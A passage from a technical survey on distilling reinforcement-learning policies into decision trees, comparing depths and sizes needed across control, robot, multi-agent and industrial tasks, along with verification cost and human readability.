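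A controller solves a task if its average return over 100 episodes reaches the threshold in the last column. In MountainCar, each step subtracts one point from the return, so a threshold of −110 means reaching the hilltop in 110 steps on average. CartPole-SwingUp and Pendulum have no official threshold, so Engelhardt and colleagues set one for each by watching episodes and judging which swing-ups looked quick and stable.

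### Imitation, DAgger and VIPER

The simplest way to extract a tree is imitation, which trains it only on recordings of the teacher's episodes. Engelhardt and colleagues describe two weaknesses of this data. A teacher that balances a pole well spends nearly all its time close to the upright position, so the recordings contain thousands of almost identical states, which far outnumber the few that matter. The recordings also leave out the states that the teacher avoids, so the tree may have no training examples for the states it reaches after an error.

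DAgger, from Ross and colleagues, fills this gap with states that the tree itself reaches:

1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and train a tree on them.
2. Let the tree control the system and record the states it visits.
3. Query the teacher for its action in each of those states and add the pairs to the data.
4. Train a new tree on all the data so far and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

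The first few trees may be so poor that they visit states no good tree would reach. Ross and colleagues therefore let the teacher take over on a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. In their experiments, the simple version above, where the teacher acts only in the first round, often worked best.

Their guarantee is that, with enough rounds and data, at least one learned policy has an error on its own states close to ε, the smallest average error that any single policy of the permitted kind can achieve on the collected states. This guarantee may be weak for trees of depth 2, because ε may be large. The proof also assumes a convex loss and a learner that finds the best policy for the data in each round. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, so DAgger is a heuristic without a guarantee for trees. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the same about their own method.

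VIPER changes only the training step. Before fitting each tree, it samples a new data set from the collected pairs, choosing a state more often when the worst action there would lose more return. CART then fits the tree to this data set.

### One test for cart-pole, 769 nodes for Pong

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on a variant of cart-pole in which the cart must move to the right while the pole stays up for 200 steps. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the full return. No smaller tree can do this, because a tree without tests always pushes the same way and the pole falls.

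Atari Pong needed much larger trees. Bastani and colleagues trained trees with depth limits from 4 to 16, using either VIPER or DAgger, which lacks VIPER's weighting, and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. A perfect score is 21. The table also lists the minimum possible depth for a tree of each size.

| Score in Pong | Nodes, VIPER | Least depth | Nodes, DAgger | Least depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
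| 0 | 31 | 4 | 127 | 6 |
| 20 | 127 | 6 | 3,459 | 11 |
| 21 | 769 | 9 | 7,967 | 12 |

Among trees with a perfect score, the weighting reduces the number of nodes tenfold but the minimum possible depth by only three levels, because each level can double a tree's size. Someone tracing a single decision may therefore notice little difference, but a program that has to examine the whole tree benefits much more. Computing how far a state can shift before the tree's action changes took Bastani and colleagues under 3 seconds per state for the VIPER tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the DAgger tree.

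The last point is also expensive: going from 20 to 21 takes VIPER from 127 nodes to 769.

### Sampling beyond the teacher's path

Engelhardt and colleagues compared plain imitation with two other ways of choosing the training states. None of the three uses the teacher's action values, so all three work with any teacher.

Their bounding-box method samples at random from a region around the teacher's path. It first runs the teacher and finds, for each state variable i, the lowest value Lᵢ, the highest value Uᵢ and the interquartile range IQRᵢ, which is the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile. It then draws states uniformly from the box with sides

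[Lᵢ − 1.5 · IQRᵢ, Uᵢ + 1.5 · IQRᵢ],

cuts off whatever lies outside the task's own limits, and queries the teacher in each state. Some of these states may be physically impossible. Pendulum, for instance, describes an angle by its sine and cosine, and two numbers drawn independently rarely belong to the same angle. For that task Engelhardt and colleagues drew the angle and computed both numbers from it, but other tasks may contain less obvious constraints. The teacher's answers can also be poor in places it never visits.

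The iterative method is close to DAgger, but it collects states with the best tree from any round instead of the newest one. It starts with 20,000 pairs from the teacher's episodes and trains ten trees of the chosen depth. After running each one, it picks the tree with the highest return so far, draws 1,000 of the states that tree visited, and adds them to the data with the teacher's actions. After ten rounds it has 30,000 pairs, as many as the other two methods use.

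Engelhardt and colleagues used each method to train trees of every depth from 1 to 10, with ten repetitions. They used CART for the axis-parallel trees. For the oblique trees, they used an algorithm that starts from random cuts and gives very uneven results, so they trained ten trees each time and kept the best.

### The depth table

The table gives the smallest depth at which each combination solved the task. "10+" means that no depth up to 10 was enough.

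| Task | Teacher's episodes, axis-parallel | Teacher's episodes, oblique | Bounding box, oblique | Iterative, axis-parallel | Iterative, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 | 10+ | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CartPole-SwingUp | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 10+ | 7 |
| LunarLander | 10+ | 10+ | 2 | 10+ | 2 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 1 | 1 | (1) | 1 | 1 |
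| Pendulum | 10+ | 9 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum | 38+ | 37+ | 35+ | 35+ | 18 |

Axis-parallel trees trained on the teacher's episodes failed on LunarLander, Pendulum and CartPole-SwingUp at every depth. Oblique trees with iterative sampling solved the same three tasks at depths 2, 5 and 7.

On LunarLander, oblique trees failed when they learned only from the teacher's episodes, and axis-parallel trees failed even with iterative sampling. Oblique trees solved the task at depth 2 with either iterative sampling or sampling from the bounding box, so the iterative procedure is not essential. Both sampling methods supply training states from outside the teacher's episodes. The resulting tree has three tests and four leaves and is specified by 31 numbers, compared with 9,797 for the teacher network.

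On Pendulum, oblique tests alone reduced the required depth to 9, iterative sampling alone reduced it to 7, and the two together reduced it to 5. A good teacher swings the arm up quickly and then keeps it still, so its recordings cover only a thin strip of the state space. The first few rounds of iterative sampling added states from much of the rest, and the return rose steeply in those rounds.

CartPole-SwingUp required both changes and still needed a tree of depth 7. A full oblique tree of that depth over five variables contains 890 numbers, and a reader must compute seven weighted sums to follow one decision.

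The bounding box did badly on Acrobot, where every other combination needed only a single test. This may be because the box includes impossible states, since Acrobot describes two angles by their sines and cosines. On MountainCar, the bounding box had trouble because the teacher chooses bad actions in a corner of the state space that the teacher's own episodes never enter.

Part of the iterative method's lead may come from extra attempts. It keeps the best of 110 oblique trees at each depth, while plain imitation keeps the best of ten. It also takes about ten times as long, with one run over all depths of Acrobot taking 1,189 seconds instead of 125. Giving plain imitation the same number of attempts would have separated the effect of better data from that of more attempts, but Engelhardt and colleagues did not do this. More attempts alone are unlikely to explain the LunarLander result, however,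 because the bounding box method found a solution at depth 2 while keeping the best of only ten trees.

### What a single oblique test can do

The depth-1 tree for MountainCar has the test

0.3072x − 34.55v ≤ −0.1461,

where x is the car's position and v its velocity. If the test is true, the car accelerates to the right, and otherwise to the left. Near the bottom of the valley, at about x = −0.5, the action switches almost exactly at v = 0, so the car accelerates in whichever direction it is already moving. Further to the left it starts pushing right slightly before it has stopped rolling backwards. This rule reached the hilltop in about 107 steps. Because the switching line is slanted, axis-parallel trees needed depth 3.

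For CartPole, the single test is a weighted sum of all four variables, with by far the largest weight on the pole's angle. Engelhardt and colleagues varied the weights one at a time and found that the cart's velocity hardly matters, since setting its weight to zero left the return unchanged. In *MoËT*, Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues (2019) had already found a single oblique rule for the 200-step version. Their rule gives the cart's velocity a weight of 7.2 and the pole's angle a weight of 20.6, so two quite different policies of depth 1 balance the pole.

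### Deeper soft trees on Mountain Car

In 2020, Dahlin and colleagues compared ordinary axis-parallel trees with soft trees. Their Mountain Car teacher always reached the hilltop but took 154 steps on average, far above the 110-step threshold for solving the task. They recorded 1,500 of its episodes, balanced the data so that each of the three actions appeared equally often, and used plain imitation to train both kinds of tree at depths 2 to 9.

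The axis-parallel trees agreed with the teacher more closely with each added level, and from depth 7 they matched or slightly exceeded its return. The soft trees improved only up to depth 5, where their return was close to the teacher's. Deeper soft trees agreed with the teacher less and had lower returns.

Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the deeper soft trees overfitted the data. This is possible, but a soft tree of depth 9 has only about 3,000 parameters for this task, and the training set had 167,085 examples. Gradient training may instead have worked less well on the larger trees. In either case, the decline reflects the training rather than a lack of capacity, because a soft tree of depth 9 can represent everything that one of depth 5 can.

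Another experiment used a car-racing game in which the controller receives a 96 × 96 greyscale image. Soft trees never completed a lap. Axis-parallel trees matched the teacher from depth 16 on a single track, and at depth 20 when one tree had to drive on three tracks. These depths are hard to interpret because the car always started from the same point and drove on the training tracks, so a tree that tests individual pixels could succeed by memorising one lap.

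### Pruning large trees

One can train a single large tree and cut it back instead of training a new tree for each depth. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled published teachers into axis-parallel trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compared three ways of pruning them. One cuts off everything below a given depth. Another turns a node into a leaf if nearly all the training states that reach it have the same action. After every cut, the program merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which doesn't change the policy.

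The third pruning method did best on most tasks. It runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, removes a batch of the least visited nodes, and measures the return again. If the return has fallen too far, it restores the nodes and tries each half of the batch separately. This protects nodes that are rarely visited but necessary, such as those used to right a falling pole.

The return after step i must be at least

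R_min = min( max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ ).

Here Rᵢ₋₁ is the return before the step, Δ is the largest loss permitted in one step, Φ is an absolute floor, and Γ is the original return minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 500, Δ is 25 and Φ is 450. The first cut must leave a return of at least 475. If it leaves 480, the next must leave at least 455. Losses can add up over successive cuts, but the return may never fall below 450.

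Before any pruning, the distilled trees did about as well as their teachers on most of the small tasks.

| Task | Teacher's return | Return of the unpruned tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 | −86 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | 262 | 236 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |

The LunarLander tree solved the task although its teacher did not. It is axis-parallel, so it shows that such trees can land the spacecraft despite the "10+" in both axis-parallel columns of the depth table. A tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves only if it is perfectly balanced. Ringer and Tokic limited the number of leaves, not the depth, so their tree could have long branches where the decisions are difficult.

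Pruning brought the CartPole tree down to six leaves without lowering its return. A tree with six leaves has at least three levels.

For LunarLander with continuous actions, the return fell from 236 at 1,024 leaves to 138 at 116 leaves, then rose to 206 at 32 leaves. The 32-leaf tree is just above the threshold of 200, but the returns of its individual episodes have a standard deviation of 91, and the trees with 33 and 31 leaves averaged 194 and 168. Establishing that the 32-leaf tree solves the task would require a new set of episodes.

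### Why a sweep gives only an upper bound

Like an unfinished exact search, a depth sweep can show that a depth is enough but cannot rule a depth out, because it tests only the trees that training finds.

The LunarLander results show that a depth sweep can greatly overestimate the depth a tree needs. Oblique trees trained on the teacher's episodes failed at all ten depths, yet an oblique tree of depth 2 solves the task. The search space of the failed training runs included that tree.

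Returns that fall as depth increases are another sign of imperfect training. Replacing a leaf with a test that has the same action on both sides can make any tree deeper without changing its behaviour, so the best achievable return never falls with depth, but the measured return often does. Dahlin and colleagues found that on cart-pole, axis-parallel trees of depth 2 and of depths 4 to 9 all balanced the pole for the full 200 steps, while the tree of depth 3 did not. The bounding-box result for MountainCarContinuous is in brackets because its trees also got worse with depth, solving the task at depth 1 but falling below the threshold at depths 2 and 3.

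Training without a teacher can sometimes find shallower trees than imitation does. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduced DTPO, which starts from a single leaf that picks actions at random. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It then shifts the action probabilities in the visited states towards those actions and fits a new tree to the shifted probabilities. At the end, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

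On the 500-step CartPole, DTPO found a near-optimal tree with four leaves and a depth of 2. The tree first tests which way the pole is turning, then which way it leans. Engelhardt and colleagues had needed depth 3 for axis-parallel trees on the same task. In a separate comparison with at most 16 leaves, DTPO's trees averaged 494 points and VIPER's averaged 367. VIPER's teachers averaged 306 in that experiment, so its trees scored poorly because of their teachers rather than their size.

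More recently, Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026), in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees*, trained oblique trees directly by gradient descent. They wrote the tree as a network of ReLU neurons that gives exactly the same output, so training improves the tree itself and not a softened version of it. On tasks with discrete actions, including cart-pole, Acrobot and LunarLander, these trees matched neural networks and did better than trees trained by imitation. They fixed the depth before training, so these results are also upper bounds on the depth needed.

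A tree without tests always takes the same action. It cannot balance a pole, and it cannot solve Mountain Car because the car is too weak to drive straight up the hill. The minimum depth for oblique trees is therefore exactly 1 on CartPole and both versions of Mountain Car. Nobody has a similar argument for LunarLander, Pendulum or CartPole-SwingUp, so the depths of 2, 5 and 7 may not be minimal.

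Even the upper bounds are somewhat uncertain, because they come from average returns over a limited number of episodes. When many trees are trained, the highest average among them is probably a little too high. Vasic and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their selected models. The results hardly changed on cart-pole and Pong, and on the other tasks most of the best models stayed among the best.

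### Different standards for the same task

Published depths for one task can differ simply because the studies set different requirements. Cart-pole is the clearest example, because nearly everyone uses it.

| Study | Steps | Tests | Requirement | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 200, moving right | Axis-parallel | Full return | 1 |
| Dahlin and colleagues | 200 | Axis-parallel | Full return | 2, the shallowest they tried |
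| Vos and Verwer | 500 | Axis-parallel | Near-optimal return in the best of six runs | 2 |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 500 | Axis-parallel | Average of at least 475 | 3 |
| Ringer and Tokic | 500 | Axis-parallel | No loss of return from pruning | At least 3 (six leaves) |
| Vasic and colleagues | 200 | Axis-parallel | No further gain in return or agreement | 8 |
| Engelhardt and colleagues | 500 | Oblique | Average of at least 475 | 1 |

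Vasic and colleagues arrived at the depth of 8 by sweeping the depth of VIPER trees to find where more depth stopped helping. By this standard, Acrobot needs depth 15, Mountain Car 12, LunarLander 20 and Pong 30. Engelhardt and colleagues solved Acrobot with a single axis-parallel test, so the other fourteen levels either improve a score that already counts as a solution or match the teacher's actions more closely. In Pong, VIPER trees had reached the maximum score within depth 16, so the levels beyond that probably improve agreement with the teacher more than return.

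Raising the target from the official threshold to the teacher's own return also increases the depth required. With oblique trees and iterative sampling, Engelhardt and colleagues needed depth 4 instead of 1 on MountainCar, 3 instead of 2 on LunarLander and 6 instead of 5 on Pendulum. On CartPole-SwingUp, no tree up to depth 10 reached the teacher's return, although the depth-8 tree came close. The extra levels can improve performance very little, since one of their depth-1 trees on MountainCar took 104 steps and the teacher took 101.

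However, a lower performance target does not always mean a shallower tree. Dahlin and colleagues needed depth 7 to match a Mountain Car teacher that took 154 steps, while Engelhardt and colleagues needed only depth 3 to match one that took 110. Both used axis-parallel trees and plain imitation. The teachers were different networks, and a slow teacher may switch between actions in a more complicated pattern than a fast one. Balancing the training data may also have made a difference, because it changes which states the tree's limited number of tests is used on.

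Pendulum has no official threshold, so researchers choose their own. Ringer and Tokic set it at −200, which allows an average loss of one point per step. Their teacher's return of −174 meets this threshold but would miss the −170 that Engelhardt and colleagues require. Vos and Verwer changed the task itself, allowing the controller only full torque in either direction. With 16 leaves, which fit in a tree of depth 4, the best of six runs on this version was near-optimal. Three VIPER runs with the same number of leaves averaged −207, so whether 16 leaves are enough depends on whether one counts the best run or a typical one. The best run is the right one to use when asking whether a tree of that size exists.

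The swing-up task also differs between studies. Vos and Verwer used a version with two actions, while Engelhardt and colleagues added a third that applies no force to the cart. The text of the DTPO paper reports that near-optimal returns on the two-action version take 64 leaves, but a figure caption gives at least 128. Trees of these sizes must have depths of at least 6 and 7, respectively.

The choice of inputs can also hide part of a tree's complexity. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* uses a tree of depth 7 to balance a pole with continuous torque, with an extra input equal to the pole's angle plus a multiple of its turning speed. A test on this input is oblique in the original variables, so the tree is not really axis-parallel. The training data also came from episodes with random noise added to the teacher's actions, to teach the tree to recover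 from disturbances. The tree kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The extra input and the noise probably both made a shallow tree easier to find, but the study doesn't show how many levels they saved, because it fixed the depth at 7 in advance and did not train a tree without the extra input.

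## Tree size in locomotion, multi-agent and industrial control tasks

Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 state variables, and its controller must set a torque at each of six joints in every step. The classic control tasks have at most eight state variables and one or two actions. Both differences make trees larger. The torques are especially hard to reproduce because they vary smoothly, while a leaf with a constant can output only one value for each joint.

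### What a constant leaf costs

Suppose the teacher's torque rises linearly from −1 to 1 as one state variable goes from 0 to 1. A tree of depth d can divide this range into 2^d equal intervals and output the middle torque in each, so its error is at most 2^−d. Keeping the error below 0.01 takes depth 7. A single leaf with a linear formula would reproduce the torque exactly.

The depth grows quickly if the torque depends on more variables. Let the torque be a weighted sum of n variables that vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, with no weight equal to zero. In a box with sides ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the best constant has a mean squared error of

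(w₁²ℓ₁² + … + wₙ²ℓₙ²) / 12.

For a given volume, this is smallest when all the products wᵢℓᵢ have the same size, and it is then proportional to the volume to the power 2/n. The volumes of the L leaves add up to 1, so the average over the whole tree is smallest when each leaf has volume 1/L. Taking the square root gives

typical error ≥ c · L^(−1/n) ≥ c · 2^(−d/n),

where c depends only on n and the weights. Halving the error therefore takes n more levels, one more than for the slanted boundary of a policy with two actions. If a torque depended on all 17 variables of Half Cheetah, two halvings would take 34 levels and about 17 billion leaves.

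Each leaf also has to set all six joints. Even if three torque levels per joint were enough, a tree that used every combination would need at least 3⁶ = 729 leaves, and so a depth of at least 10. Using a separate tree for each joint could make each tree much smaller, but a reader would have to follow six trees to understand the policy.

Control policies for real robots are probably easier to copy than these calculations suggest. A running robot repeats a cycle of movements, so its states may stay close to a loop in the state space, and the tree would need fine detail only near that loop.

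### Running and walking robots

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used VIPER's approach to extract a regression tree for Half Cheetah. The tree had 9,757 nodes, which means it had 4,879 leaves and a depth of at least 13. It earned a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Ringer and Tokic limited their trees to 1,024 leaves. The table shows their trees before pruning.

| Task | Leaves | Least depth | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Share kept |
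|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah, Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 | 13 | 4,189 | 4,014 | 96% |
| Half Cheetah, Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 | 10 at the limit | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 | 10 at the limit | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |
| Swimmer, Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 | 10 at the limit | 355 | 355 | 100% |

The 46% understates how far the Walker2d tree is behind its teacher, because both returns include one point per step just for staying up, or about 1,000 points in a full episode. If the robot stayed up throughout under both, the tree earned 815 points for movement and the teacher 2,917. The tree's return has a standard deviation of 1,061, so the robot it controlled probably fell early in many episodes.

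Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the shortfall on Half Cheetah and Walker2d. They did not test this with larger trees because of the computation required. Their training data may also have contributed, since it came only from the teacher's own runs.

The Half Cheetah results also show how much the required tree size depends on the teacher. The tree with at most 1,024 leaves kept only 56% of its teacher's return, but it earned about 1,000 points more than the 2018 tree with nearly five times as many leaves. Unless the two versions of the task differ a lot, a return of 4,000 does not require 4,879 leaves, and the 2018 tree was that large because of the network it copied or the way it was built.

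### Forty thousand surrogates

Kohler and colleagues distilled published networks into about 40,000 surrogates for their 2025 comparison of interpretable policies. About 35,000 were for classic control, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games, where the policy received a list of objects instead of an image. The surrogates were linear formulas, small networks, and axis-parallel and oblique trees with nominal sizes from 4 to 128 nodes. The training program allowed twice as many leaves as the nominal size, so the largest trees could have 256 leaves, which would require a depth of at least 8.

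On classic control, the surrogates almost always matched their teachers. They scored lower than their teachers on average on the robots and the Atari games, though some small surrogates still solved Half Cheetah and Pong. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 state variables. The criteria for solving the robot tasks were fairly lenient, because Kohler and colleagues lowered thresholds that they considered too strict. For Half Cheetah, they required a return of 3,000, about a third of the return of Ringer and Tokic's teacher.

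The surrogates that earned the most reward tended to be small networks on classic control tasks and trees on the Atari games. On the robots, surrogates trained with DAgger did better than those trained only on the teacher's runs, which supports the suspicion that better data would have helped the Half Cheetah and Walker2d trees above.

Kohler and colleagues also tried to predict a good surrogate's complexity from the properties of its task. The number of state variables was the most useful predictor of the time a surrogate takes to compute an action, accounting for 81% of the total importance. It was also the most useful predictor of the surrogate's size in bytes, but accounted for only 36%. This fits the theory that more variables require more tests. However, the comparison covers just 16 tasks, and the ones with the most variables are all Atari games, so it cannot separate the effect of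 the number of variables from that of whatever else makes those games hard.

### Linear formulas in the leaves

A decision tree whose leaves can contain linear formulas needs no tests at all to control some robots. As Kohler and colleagues note, Mania and colleagues showed in 2018 that purely linear policies can solve MuJoCo tasks. Copying a particular network may still take many leaves, because the policy it learned may not be close to linear.

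*ORCAID* (2026) combines linear leaves with oblique tests. It builds its rules as follows:

1. Run the network and group the visited states into clusters, so that thousands of nearly identical states do not dominate the data.
2. Draw new states around the cluster centres, with some random noise, and query the network for its action in each.
3. Split the data with an oblique test. The program tries many random tests, fits a linear formula for every action on both sides, and keeps the test with the smallest squared error. If that error is still too large, an evolutionary search adjusts the test.
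4. Stop splitting where a linear formula fits well enough, and drop variables that hardly affect the fit.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves if one formula can serve both.
6. Improve the rules with DAgger, adding only states where they clearly disagree with the network.

For Mountain Car with a continuous force, this produced a tree of depth 3 that merging reduced to two rules. With position x and speed v rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, one rule applies a force of 0.8x + 0.4 and the other 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. Together they match the network's return. Merging leaves reduces the number of formulas, but a reader may still have to check three conditions to find out which one applies. Engelhardt and colleagues solved the same task with one test, so depth 3 isn't the minimum.

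*ORCAID* compares its rules with ordinary trees on nine tasks. The ordinary trees sometimes kept less than 75% of the network's return. They did badly on the inverted double pendulum because their output jumps between constant leaves, and a slightly wrong force can topple the upper pole. The new rules kept at least as much of the return as the ordinary trees, and they were much smaller on every task except Half Cheetah, where the ordinary tree earned far less.

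The closest competitor was Cubist, an older program that also puts linear formulas in its leaves but tests one variable at a time. Cubist's returns were competitive on most tasks, and on Half Cheetah its average was slightly higher, though within the margin of error. Its models were always larger. This suggests that most of the gain in return over ordinary trees comes from the linear leaves, and that the oblique tests mainly reduce model size.

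A shallow tree of this kind can still take a long time to read. On Half Cheetah, a leaf with six linear formulas over 17 variables can contain 108 numbers, and an oblique test can contain 18. A full tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, so it can contain up to 990 numbers before simplification. A tree with 1,024 constant leaves contains 6,144 torques, plus a variable and a threshold for each of its 1,023 tests.

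### Teams of agents

Trees for several agents can be small if each agent has a simple job. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) trained soft trees with 2 to 32 leaves directly by reinforcement learning, then hardened each tree by keeping only the most heavily weighted variable in each test and the most probable action in each leaf. In one task, the same tree controlled two drones that had to stay above two spreading wildfires. The hardened tree scored −36.4 and the best network −86.7, where 0 would be perfect.

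The winning wildfire tree never outputs a move south or east. It checks only the distances to the north and west, which works because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. A reader can see this by inspecting the tree and conclude that the tree would fail on a fire that spread the other way.

Hardening reduced performance more in a StarCraft II mini-game, where three units hunt for enemies and each has 37 inputs and ten possible actions. The soft tree scored 6.6, the same as the network, but the hardened tree scored only 4.2.

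In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a harder task requires much larger trees. Five drones on a 20×20 grid exchange messages to find and capture three targets without colliding. Each drone can move in four directions or stay in place. The researchers fitted a tree to each drone's network and varied the depth limit.

| Depth limit | Inner nodes per tree | Agreement with the network | Properties satisfied |
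|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | At most 1,023 | 91.2% | – |
| 12 | At most 4,095 | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | About 1,800 | 97.9% | 16 of 18 |
| 20 | About 4,200 | 98.3% | 16 of 18 |

Increasing the depth from 10 to 15 cuts the disagreement from 8.8% to 2.1%. The next five levels more than double the size of the tree but remove only 0.4 percentage points. One reason may be that 100,000 training examples leave only about 24 for each leaf of the deepest tree. Another is that the network has a memory, whereas the tree has only a few inputs that summarise the past, so some disagreement may remain at any depth, as in Pong.

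The choice of inputs affected agreement far more than those last five levels did. With the 14 raw observations, trees of depth 15 agreed with the network in 78.2% of cases. Replacing these with 50 calculated inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of different messages received, raised agreement at the same depth to 97.9%. Like the extra input in the pendulum study, the calculated inputs replace many tests that the tree would otherwise need, but the tree's depth does not include the computation that produces them.

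How closely the trees matched the teacher also depended on the teacher's design. The trees agreed with networks that communicate through continuous signals, instead of a fixed set of 128 messages, in only about 85% of cases. These networks performed the task almost as well as the fixed-message ones, so a policy can be harder to copy without being better.

### Safety properties of the drone trees

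The 18 properties concern safety, progress and cooperation. For example, the probability of any collision during an episode must be at most 1%. The program PRISM calculated such probabilities from a model of the drones and their trees. The collision probability was 0.3%, and all five safety properties held.

The drones failed in two ways. They did not divide up their roles clearly enough, and they captured all three targets in only 43.8% of episodes, below the required 50%. The networks themselves captured all three in 48.2% of simulated episodes, so even an exact copy would have missed the 50% requirement. The 48.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the 73.8% success rate that the paper also reports for the networks.

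Agreement of 97.9% does not guarantee that the networks are as safe as the trees, because a tree with 2.1% disagreement still departs from its network about four times on average in 200 steps. The researchers' worst-case bound adds this expected number to the tree's collision probability. The result is above 4, which is uninformative as a bound on a probability, so they ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This closely matches the trees, probably because only 7% of the disagreements were in states where two drones were within two cells of each other. Most (68%) were in crowded areas with at least three drones in communication range.

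PRISM's model also differs from the trees because its leaves sometimes take a random action, depending on how mixed their data were, and because it estimates the behaviour of neighbouring drones from recorded episodes. The results are therefore good estimates for teams that start in random positions, but they don't prove that the trees are safe, and they are even weaker evidence about the networks in other conditions.

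### Heat pumps and gear changes

Industrial controllers often have few inputs, which makes small trees more practical. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) copied a network that controls a house's heat pump. The network chooses among five power levels using the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. They trained trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 tests on two months of data and evaluated them on another 14 days.

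Van Puyvelde and colleagues compared full trees of depth 2 to 5 with trees grown one test at a time. Their growing method splits the leaf whose action probabilities differ most from the network's. Given enough tests, the grown trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. The researchers treat a tree with fewer tests as easier to read, but a lopsided tree is deeper than a full tree with the same number of tests, so the method reduces the number of tests by allowing more depth.

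*Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering* (Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues, 2025) studies gear changes in an automatic car. The industry's safety standard does not cover neural networks, so engineers use lookup tables. The researchers trained 34 networks to choose a gear from the car's speed, engine speed and accelerator pedal position. They fitted trees of depth 1 to 20 to each network, using a uniform grid of 100 values per variable, and converted trees into tables.

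A table needs a row or column for every interval between thresholds. If the tree uses Nᵢ different thresholds for variable i, the table has

(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)(N₃ + 1)

entries. Their example is a tree of depth 3 with two thresholds for the car's speed, four for the engine speed and one for the pedal, so its table has 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries. The tree itself has at most eight leaves, and the table repeats their gears. The repetition gets much worse with depth. A full tree of depth 6 has 63 tests, and if these are all different and divided equally among the three variables, the table has 22³ = 10,648 entries.

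| Controller | Miles per gallon | Speed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing controller | 38.76 | 8 |

A speed fault occurs when the car strays too far from the prescribed speed for more than a second, and the test allows up to ten faults. The tree uses less fuel than the existing controller and follows the prescribed speed better, but it keeps only 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy. Laflamme and colleagues chose it from the trees for all 34 networks because it beat the existing controller at such a small size, so a typical tree of depth 3 may do worse. The trees reliably matched their networks only from about depth 9. On other driving cycles, trees of depth 3 used more fuel and varied more, while those of depth 6 behaved much like the networks.

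A tree of depth 3 is therefore enough to beat the existing controller, but these distilled trees needed about three times that depth to match the network consistently.

### A pendulum that never comes to rest

The depth-7 tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* balanced its pendulum in all 50 test episodes, but it did this by rapidly switching the direction of the force. The network's force shrinks smoothly to zero as the pole approaches the upright position. Each leaf of the tree applies a fixed force, so the pole crosses a threshold, is pushed back, and crosses it again, swinging between two angles instead of standing still.

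As on cart-pole, the return doesn't reflect this difference. In a real machine, such switching could wear out the motor. The paper reports a swing of about 0.5 radians to each side, but an episode ends if the pole leans more than about 0.21 radians. Since every episode ran its full length, the 0.5 figure must be a mistake or be on a different scale.

More depth could make the steps near the upright position smaller, and a linear leaf there could remove them. Bastani and colleagues used a linear leaf to get a provably stable cart-pole controller whose tree has a single test. A designer who cares about wear should include it in the requirement before choosing a depth.

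### The cost of verifying a larger tree

Larger trees take longer to verify. Bastani and colleagues measure how far a state can shift before the tree's action changes. For each leaf with a different action, they solve a small optimisation problem to find the nearest state in that leaf, then take the smallest distance across leaves. The time should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of leaves. Of the two trees that play Atari Pong perfectly, the DAgger tree has about ten times as many nodes as the VIPER tree, and each check took about 13 times as long.

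They also checked a network for Pong with Reluplex, a verification program for neural networks. At four of the five test states, this took 12 to 649 seconds, compared with under 3 for the VIPER tree. At the fifth, it had not finished after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons are hard to interpret because the programs that verify trees and networks are so different. This objection does not apply to the comparison between the two trees, which used the same program.

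Proofs about a whole episode can be much more sensitive to the number of leaves. In the toy version of Pong, the ball may take up to 40 steps to return to the upper half of the screen, and at each step the state can fall into any of the tree's 16 leaves, giving up to 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves. Most are impossible, and the solver finished in under five seconds, but each extra level can double the number of leaves, so one more level could raise the count to 32⁴⁰.

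For the drones, verification took 52 minutes at depth 15 and 71% longer at depth 20. Increasing the number of drones from five to seven had a larger effect, raising the time to 3 hours and 46 minutes.

### Whether people can follow the trees

Silva and colleagues tested readability by giving 15 participants a tree for cart-pole, a list of if-then rules, and a network simplified by rounding its weights and removing its nonlinear steps. For each policy, the participants worked out which action it would take in five states. They rated the tree and the list as easier to use than the network and finished faster with both. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

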